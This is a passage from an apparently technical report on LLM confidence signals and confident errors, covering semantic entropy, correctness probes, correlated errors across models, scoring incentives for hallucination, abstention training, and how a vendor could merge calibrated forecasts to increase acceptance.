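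Statisticians have proved a similar result for conformal prediction. For a 90% guarantee to hold in every individual case, the prediction sets would have to include each possible answer, however implausible, about 90% of the time.

The argument doesn't apply to questions that recur often enough to have their own record of checked answers. It also fails if similar questions have similar error rates, because checked answers to some are then evidence about the others. It is often reasonable to assume this, but the calibration data can't fully confirm it.

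Suppose B's developer fixed the threshold at 90% in advance, found 25 errors in 500 accepted calibration answers, and certified an error rate of at most 6.9% with 95% confidence. The 95% confidence means that the developer's procedure sets the limit too low for at most 5% of calibration sets. If this set is not one of those, and new questions come from the same population, at most 6.9% of the answers that B accepts will disagree with the reference.

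Someone who knows only that B accepted the answer can reasonably put the chance that it matches the reference at about 93% or more. But this user also knows that the question is about tax, and the certificate includes no separate error rate for tax questions. The certificate would also be the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

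## Confident errors: mistakes the signal does not mark

Any confidence threshold that accepts a useful number of answers will accept some wrong ones, and people have the least reason to check the wrong answers with the highest scores. Some of these confident errors are expected, since even a calibrated model is wrong on about 1 in 20 of the answers it gives with 95% confidence. Others have lasting causes, so the model repeats the mistake whenever someone asks the same question, and the usual signals are poor at detecting them.

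### How a model can be wrong and sure

If most pages in the training data that mention a date have it wrong, a model that has learned well will be confident in the wrong date. The pages may also have been right when they were written but have since gone out of date. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many reliably but sometimes presented outdated information as current.

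A model can also misread a question in the same way each time. Several chatbots in the same test gave one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere, on topics where the rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom. High confidence may even be appropriate for such an answer, because it is correct for a slightly different question from the one the user asked. Some misreadings are unrelated to meaning. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it picked option D only about 15% of the time on a test where D was right 25% of the time. Both still avoided D after Ding shuffled the options.

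A third cause is the wording of the prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for the national animal of Greenland, and it answered "polar bear" in all six attempts. When the prompt opened with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, the model answered "Arctic fox". Someone who saw only the second answer could easily conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

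### Why every sample can share the mistake

Asking a model the same question again exposes only mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If the model gives the same wrong year for a battle every time, repeating the question will not reveal the error.

1. The model's weights and the prompt together fix a probability for each possible answer. Here the wrong year has a probability of 95%.
2. Each sample is a random draw from these probabilities. The weights and the prompt stay the same, so whatever made the wrong year likely in the first sample makes it equally likely in the others.
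3. All ten samples give the wrong year with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. When they do, semantic entropy is zero.
4. On another question, the right year has a probability of 95%. The chance of ten matching answers is again 60%.

We cannot distinguish these two questions using a score that depends only on how much the samples agree. Taking a thousand samples would measure the 95% more precisely in both cases, but would add no evidence about the battle. Agreement is useful only to the extent that, over many questions, models give high probabilities to right answers more often than to wrong ones. This has to be measured for each model and type of question.

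Ding had 53 students each draw 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the recorded results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with about the same overall accuracy, reached 80% agreement in 62% of results, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. In a separate comparison, asking the smaller model to reason step by step reduced its error rate at that level of agreement from 39% to 28%. A few of the test's answer keys may be wrong, which would make the models look less accurate than they are.

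Other checks change more than the random draws:

| What the check changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The random draws | Answers that vary between attempts | Anything that the weights and prompt make likely |
| The wording, or the order of options | Errors tied to one phrasing or position | Falsehoods that the model gives however anyone asks |
| The model | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that several models have learned |
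| The evidence, by looking the answer up | All of the above, if the source is right | Errors in the source itself |

### Zero entropy and the risk floor

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, examined what shared mistakes do to a system that abstains. They gave four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge; BioASQ, which draws on biomedical research abstracts; and MedicalQA, which consists of medical exam questions without the answer options. They compared semantic entropy from ten samples with a correctness probe that reads the model's activations before it answers, and with a score that combines the two. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

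| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

Semantic entropy looks like a good signal for Qwen, at 0.844, but it could not separate right answers from wrong ones when it was zero or close to it, as it was for a large share of Qwen's answers. The probe gave these answers a wide range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

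A high AUROC can hide this problem. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. Entropy is zero for 400 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, and it ranks the other 500 answers perfectly. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one has lower entropy in 80% of cases, and the two tie at zero in another 16%. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.88. Yet even the strictest possible threshold accepts all 500 answers with zero entropy, and 20% of those are wrong, so a user who needs an error rate of 5% can't get it from this signal.

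A different signal could have the same AUROC without such a limit. If it ranked 300 of the right answers above all other answers and sorted the rest with an AUROC of 0.70, its overall AUROC would also be 0.88, but a model using it could answer 30% of the questions without error.

Phillips and colleagues call the limit a risk floor. They found one for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, where the model answered about half the questions correctly. With entropy-based signals alone, the error rate among accepted answers stayed above 15% at every useful level of coverage. When they tuned a threshold to a strict target on calibration data, the error rate on the test questions was well above it. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor and brought the results closer to the targets.

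Choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the wrong signal here. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC (0.811, compared with 0.791 for the combination), but the combination's risk-coverage curve was closer to the oracle's (an area of 0.114 between the curves, compared with 0.132 for semantic entropy). These differences are small for a test set of 150 questions. At 20% coverage, the measured error rate depends on only 30 answers.

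The paper reports that combining signals generally helps, which is true for the entropy measures that need less computation. Adding the probe to the average log-probability of the answer's tokens raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, but adding it to full semantic entropy raised AUROC in only 5, including all three for Qwen. The largest loss was for Ministral on MedicalQA, where AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628. The probe alone scored 0.569 there, barely better than chance, so the combination mixed a fairly good signal with a weak one. Developers should therefore test a combination on the model and type of questions they plan to use it with.

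### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may make a confident error because it never learned the right answer. To exclude such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, asked each question six times with a plain prompt and kept only questions where all six answers matched the reference. They then asked these questions again after a different opening, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer by the probability of its first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy.

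An answer counted as certain if it scored above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above that threshold. Errors had higher probabilities after further training as an assistant. About 20% of the errors by a base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of at least 50%, while about 20% of those by the assistant version had a probability of at least 90%.

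One objection is that the openings were odd. In the later *HACK* study, Simhi and colleagues also used 56 prompts that were more ordinary, and people rated a sample of them as neutral. Across four types of prompt, the models gave wrong answers to between just under 4% and 14% of the questions they had earlier answered correctly six times. With the ordinary prompts, between 9% and 43% of these errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Multiplying the extremes for the ordinary prompts gives a rough range of one confident error in 300 such questions to one in 20.

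Another objection is that six matching answers do not prove that a model has the knowledge. *HACK* tested this by steering models along the average difference between their activations for right and wrong answers. This difference contains no facts about the particular question, so steering should help mainly when the model can already produce the right answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that models had earlier answered correctly, and 5% to 7% of those on questions they had always got wrong. This supports the distinction between the two groups, though steering left most errors in the first group uncorrected.

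Confident errors tended to recur on the same questions, which suggests they are not just the errors that any threshold between two overlapping groups leaves on the wrong side. For Mistral on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41% on average when certainty was measured by token probability, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Rewording a question will therefore expose some confident errors and leave others in place.

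The researchers then tested several remedies on the confident errors. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst, followed by methods that abstain when certainty is low. The abstention methods were partly bound to do poorly, because the team had selected these errors for their high certainty. But they looked good when the team averaged over all errors, so a developer who saw only the average would not have noticed the problem. Probes did better. A probe trained with extra examples of confident errors did best, beating the other methods by 1 to 5 percentage points, but it still missed some of these errors.

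### Agreement between different models

Asking a second model, unlike resampling the first, changes the weights as well as the random draws. If the two models made mistakes independently, their agreement would be strong evidence that an answer is correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' mistakes are independent, using answers from more than 350 models. In one dataset of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

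To see what this does to the value of agreement, suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and both models are wrong on 4% of questions. They choose the same wrong option on a third of those and are both right on 64% of all questions, so about 2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, both are wrong on about 10% of questions. If they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, about 8% of the answers they agree on are wrong, four times the share when errors are independent.

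The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Answers were counted as right if they matched the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings.

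Choosing models from different families helps little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with 15 open models, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when they used a simple type of probe to read the models' judgments, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula explains why, since two models that are each often wrong will often be wrong together even if their errors are independent. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than a less similar one.

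Large groups of models can share a mistake. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so the true share could be lower. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

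Contradictions can expose some errors that models share, without any labelled answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair a claim such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with its opposite, "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted in their written answers.

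### When the cases change

A signal can also produce confident errors when people apply it to new kinds of cases. This distribution shift can affect calibration and ranking differently. System B was right on 95% of the answers in its more confident half and 65% in the other. Suppose that on new questions these shares fall to 80% and 50%, while its confidence stays the same. Its confidence is now 15 points too high, but it still ranks the two halves correctly. A threshold of 90% still selects the more accurate half, but with an error rate of 20% instead of 5%. If accuracy instead fell to 60% in the more confident half and rose to 70% in the other, the ranking would be reversed, and the threshold would select the less accurate half.

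In practice, ranking does get worse on unfamiliar datasets. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on claims from its training datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on other datasets. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on material like their training data, but the gains did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions.

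Methods for correcting calibration, including temperature scaling, have the same weakness and can make calibration worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method that learns from token probabilities. The method was well calibrated on familiar data, but when moved from one mathematics dataset to another, it did worse than the uncorrected probabilities.

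Calibration can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examined eight models that returned sets of possible answers, which were supposed to include the right answer 90% of the time. The models ran in compressed form with a fixed amount of sampling randomness. When the researchers chose the cut-off for including an answer using this same configuration, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time. When they chose it using other configurations, the average fell to 63.9% on one question set, but only to 82.7% on another. A developer who compresses a model to save money may therefore have to calibrate it again.

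### Confident errors in frontier models

Most of the experiments on single models used small ones, and larger models might not have this problem. Ding tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 48 science questions. It showed high agreement on 88% of them, and 36% of those answers were wrong. But its overall accuracy was 58%, which is low for a model of its generation, so the way Ding ran the test may have reduced its accuracy.

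Later evidence shows that confident errors persist. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether texts contained hallucinations. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its judgments, and those judgments included 69% of its errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's model was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and somewhat overconfident when it was buried. The share of errors with high confidence depended on how the researchers scored the answers, but there were many such errors under every scoring method they tried.

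Frontier models also differ greatly in how their confidence compares with their accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models matched pieces of writing to authors of different ages. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%.

*EarthRecord* (2026) offers more encouraging results. Its models answered 226 questions about changes in land use from satellite records and stated their confidence:

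| Model | AUROC | Answers with at least 90% confidence | Correct among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 89.1% | 84.9% |

At this confidence level, GPT-6 Astra could answer almost half the questions with an error rate of about 1%. The Claude models' perfect scores are weaker evidence because those models rarely reported 90% confidence. GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence for 41% of its answers here and 88% of its judgments about hallucinations, so a threshold that works well on one task may accept nearly every answer on another.

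### Finding out which errors a signal misses

A confidence signal can help find errors even if it doesn't mark all of them. In GPT-6 Sol's judgments about hallucinations, the 12% with less than 90% confidence contained 31% of the errors. Checking only those judgments would find about 2.6 times as many errors as checking the same number at random, but it would miss the other 69%.

Other models can catch some of the remaining errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable a model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, this had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. For some pairs of models on trivia questions, though, the first model's entropy was better. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*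 (2026) looked at the 5% of answers that varied least between samples. Other models disagreed more with the wrong answers in this group than with the right ones, so a second model can catch some errors that repeated sampling misses.

The number of errors a signal catches doesn't show how many it misses. Suppose a company uses system B with a threshold of 90%, and staff review every answer below it. They find 175 errors in 500 reviewed answers. The signal would look equally valuable to them whether the 500 accepted answers contained 25 errors or 250. With 250, it would be accepting the worse half. To tell the difference, someone has to check a random sample of the accepted answers. If 5% of them are wrong, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Estimating the error rate precisely takes a sample of several hundred.

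The sample should come from the cases and the model configuration in use. The checker should record what kind of question each error concerns. In the earlier example, 20 of B's 25 confident errors were about tax law, although tax made up only a fifth of the accepted answers. Knowing this, the company can send every tax question to a person, whatever its score.

The checker also needs evidence that doesn't come from a similar model. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistake. A company that used a similar model to check B's accepted answers could miss the same errors again.

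## How training and scoring change the signal

Some of a model's confident errors come from what its developers rewarded rather than from what it learned about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of the problem to how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores zero. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

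The team reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute. Kalai and colleagues also claim that this scoring causes released models to keep guessing. That is plausible, because developers choose training data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, but they do not measure how much of the guessing the scoring causes.

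A follow-up, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how accuracy can favour the model that guesses more. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct when told to always guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

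o4-mini had higher accuracy in the ordinary test. But GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead when the prompt told both models to make their best guess, so o4-mini's lead in the ordinary test came from guessing more often. If each wrong answer lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56.

### The break-even confidence

A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

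$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds *t*.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, and at 75% it is zero.

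Under this rule, system B from the earlier example should give only the 500 answers it marks 95%, which scores 475 − 3 × 25 = 400 points. If it gave all 1,000 answers, it would score 800 − 3 × 200 = 200. System C's confidence scores are above 75% for both halves, so it would answer everything and score 200 points instead of 400.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does in an exam. In February 2026, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed.

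On the ordinary test, this check lowered the accuracy of all four models. Grok 4, for example, fell from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the check raised all four scores, with GPT-5 going from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. The paper also reports gains with no penalty, but there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so those gains aren't evidence about abstention.

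The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

### Training for accurate confidence

A stated penalty helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, and developers can train models to do this. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the most direct method, which was to state a random threshold in the prompt for each training question and score the response with the penalty rule above. The trained model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold. It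 also refused too often at a threshold of zero, where it should always have guessed.

Their second method makes the model state a confidence *p* with every answer. A separate rule then shows the answer if *p* is at least *t*. The reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. For a correct answer, this average is 2*p* − *p*², and for a wrong one it is −*p*². Both cases fit one formula:

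$$R = c - (p-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the reward is the answer's correctness minus its Brier score.

If an answer has a probability *q* of being correct, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when the stated confidence *p* equals *q*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 90% gives 0.27 and stating 100% gives 0.20. Stating the true chance always gives an average reward of *q*², so the model also gets more reward for finding answers that are more likely to be correct. Without the first *c* in the formula, the model could get a perfect reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

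Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could abstain, averaged over all thresholds. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. With natural logarithms, these gains correspond to increases in the ratio by factors of 2.2 and 1.2. The small model was better than GPT-5 at picking out its own errors on the kind of problem it had trained on, but it was not necessarily right more often, because each gain is relative to the model's own starting ratio.

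The team then tested the model on SimpleQA without having trained it on factual questions. Its calibration error was about the same as Grok 4's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that judging one's own uncertainty is a skill that carries over to new subjects and does not depend on accuracy. The mathematics result is better evidence for this than the SimpleQA result, because a model that is nearly always wrong can achieve a low calibration error by stating low confidence every time.

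One version of this training produces a confidence signal as a by-product. It uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the model's reward. When the model is rewarded for correctness, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues found this estimate to be a strong baseline.

### Incentives in the prompt

Users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it, but they can tell it how much right and wrong answers count. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt containing a request for a confidence rating, a set of payoffs and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If *p* is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only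 when *p* is above 70%. The payoffs appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

Whenever the model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway, to see which answer it had withheld. They scored abstention by adding the share of wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of right answers that it gave, then subtracting 1. Random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1.

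On PopQA, which asks about little-known facts, I-CALM's abstention scores were on average 28.7% higher across three models than those of the strongest alternative at the same coverage. GPT-5 mini was an exception. With I-CALM, it withheld 64% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its right ones, for a score of 0.44. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and accepting the same number scored 0.48. I-CALM did reduce GPT-5 mini's calibration error from 17 percentage points to 10.

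GPT-5 mini also answered more often than the announced payoffs justified. It answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, which works out to 0.34 points per question. Always abstaining would have scored 0.40. With a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered only 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, which works out to about 0.45. But the effect of the plain instruction is unpredictable, and with Llama 3 8B it reduced the share of questions answered to 0.2%.

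In tests that removed or changed parts of the prompt, the score for abstaining had the largest effect. Asking models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately, and the principles further concentrated abstentions on answers likely to be wrong.

### Learned abstention compared with a filter

A developer who can train a model can either teach it to abstain or leave it unchanged and use a separate mechanism to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on Qwen3-14B.

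Their first method, the baseline, was a filter based on the self-check described earlier, in which the model judges whether its own answer is true. They calibrated the filter's scores on 500 questions and showed an answer only if its score exceeded the threshold. The second method was a learned selector, a separately trained copy of the model that predicts from the question and answer whether the answer is correct. The third was reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors, in four variants. They ran every training procedure three times and tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which they had used in the reinforcement learning.

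The table gives averages over the two thresholds. A correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one loses *t* and an abstention earns 0, so the break-even confidence is again *t*.

| | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
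| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. The difference was largest at the 85% threshold, where the filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered about 21% of the questions with an error rate of 11%. The selector had more labelled data than the filter, so the team also fitted the filter's score to the same 8,000 labelled answers. Refitting this single score made almost no difference and left the ranking of answers unchanged. The selector improved the ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.85.

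The methods were also tested without adjustment on a second dataset, NQ-Open, which consists of questions from real web searches. The selector still ranked answers better than the filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65, but the thresholds did not carry over. At the 65% threshold, no more than 35% of the selector's answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. Its score stayed below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher.

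Some of those errors were correct answers that the strict text matching had rejected. In a partial review, one person with help from ChatGPT found 19 such answers on NQ-Open. Correcting them brought the selector's score to about −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell from the data whether the selector was worth using there.

The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show that any variant was better than another. One possible reason is that this training reinforces a response according to how far its reward exceeds the average for other responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers rather than abstentions, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same. The model can learn how to use the threshold only from a mix of answers and abstentions. The same problem may have contributed to the failure of Wu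 and colleagues' first method.

When abstention training works, the benefit may come from better answers rather than better abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, with filtering the original model's answers by semantic entropy at the same coverage. With both methods, the original model had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions whose answers were withheld. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because training had improved its answers.

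The researchers therefore trained models only for accuracy and then filtered their answers with a correctness probe. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the filtered models' error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did as well or better in 10 of 27 comparisons. A filter's threshold is also easy to change, but TruthRL's answer rate barely moved even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

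Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals, the ones a user could read, less reliable. A probe refitted to the trained model still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so the information was still in the model's activations. Developers should therefore test a confidence signal again after every round of training.

### Current models on a test that penalises errors

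Some public tests now penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100, and answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

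Scores rose quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Its score and accuracy together imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%.

The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either got wrong or declined. For Fable 5.1, the figures above imply a rate of about 73%, so even a leading model usually answered when it would have done better to decline. That isn't necessarily a poor strategy on this test, where a guess is worth making if it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

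A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the list, 1%. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a score of 0.

Two models with similar accuracy can still get very different scores. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%. Their hallucination rates were 86% and 50%, according to figures relayed by the website Live in the Future. On these figures, GPT-5.5 would score about 20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 32.

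All these figures come from the original version of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models. Most models score lower on the new version, and its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

### When the issuer gains from acceptance

The rewards described so far encourage a model to report its confidence accurately. A company selling an AI service may have a different interest, because it may earn money each time a customer acts on an answer. Jain and Perchet (2026) analyse this situation mathematically in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. They consider a forecaster who makes a long series of predictions to someone who checks only whether past forecasts are calibrated. As long as they are, that person takes each new forecast at face value and acts on it.

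Suppose a vendor runs system B and earns a fee for every answer a customer accepts. The customer loses 3 points for a wrong answer and gains 1 for a correct one, and so accepts answers with at least 75% confidence. The vendor can report the two confidence levels separately or merge them into one:

| Vendor's report | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for one half, 65% for the other | 500 | 25 | 400 |
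| 80% for every answer | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

Both reports pass a calibration test. Merging doubles the vendor's fees and halves the customer's score, and the vendor never states a false percentage.

Calibration does limit what the vendor can claim. The vendor can't mark every answer 95%, because the record would show that fewer were correct. If the customer required 85% confidence, the vendor could group the 500 stronger answers with only 250 of the weaker ones and mark them all 85%, since 637.5 expected correct answers out of 750 is 85%. It would have to mark the remaining 250 at 65%.

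Jain and Perchet prove that this pattern holds in general. In the long run, a calibrated forecaster can report any set of probabilities made by merging the true ones while preserving their averages, but no other set. For example, if the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others, the forecaster can report 60% and 40% instead by mixing the two kinds of day in the right proportions.

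Their main theorem is that the most a forecaster can gain in this way equals what the forecaster could get by publicly committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal. A listener would normally doubt that an interested party will keep to such a rule, but here the calibration test takes the place of the commitment.

One example is a financial platform that earns more when users spend longer on it. Vague forecasts keep users searching for information, while precise ones improve the platform's reputation. The true probability that the market will be in its good state is always either 5% or 95%. For some values of these two benefits, the platform does best by reporting 15% or 85% instead. It swaps the two forecasts one time in nine, so its reports stay calibrated.

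The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the true probabilities, the process behind the events is statistically stable, failing the test carries a very large penalty, and the customer has no other information. In practice, a customer might detect the merging by checking calibration separately for different kinds of question.

Merging also worsens system B's Brier score because it loses information. The score rises from 0.1375 to 0.16, or by 22.5 points over 1,000 answers. If the vendor had to pay one dollar for each of those points, it would still profit from merging if its fee for each of the 500 extra answers were more than 4.5 cents. A proper scoring rule therefore keeps reports honest only if the money that depends on the score is large enough compared with what the issuer gains from acceptance.

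### Evidence about actual models

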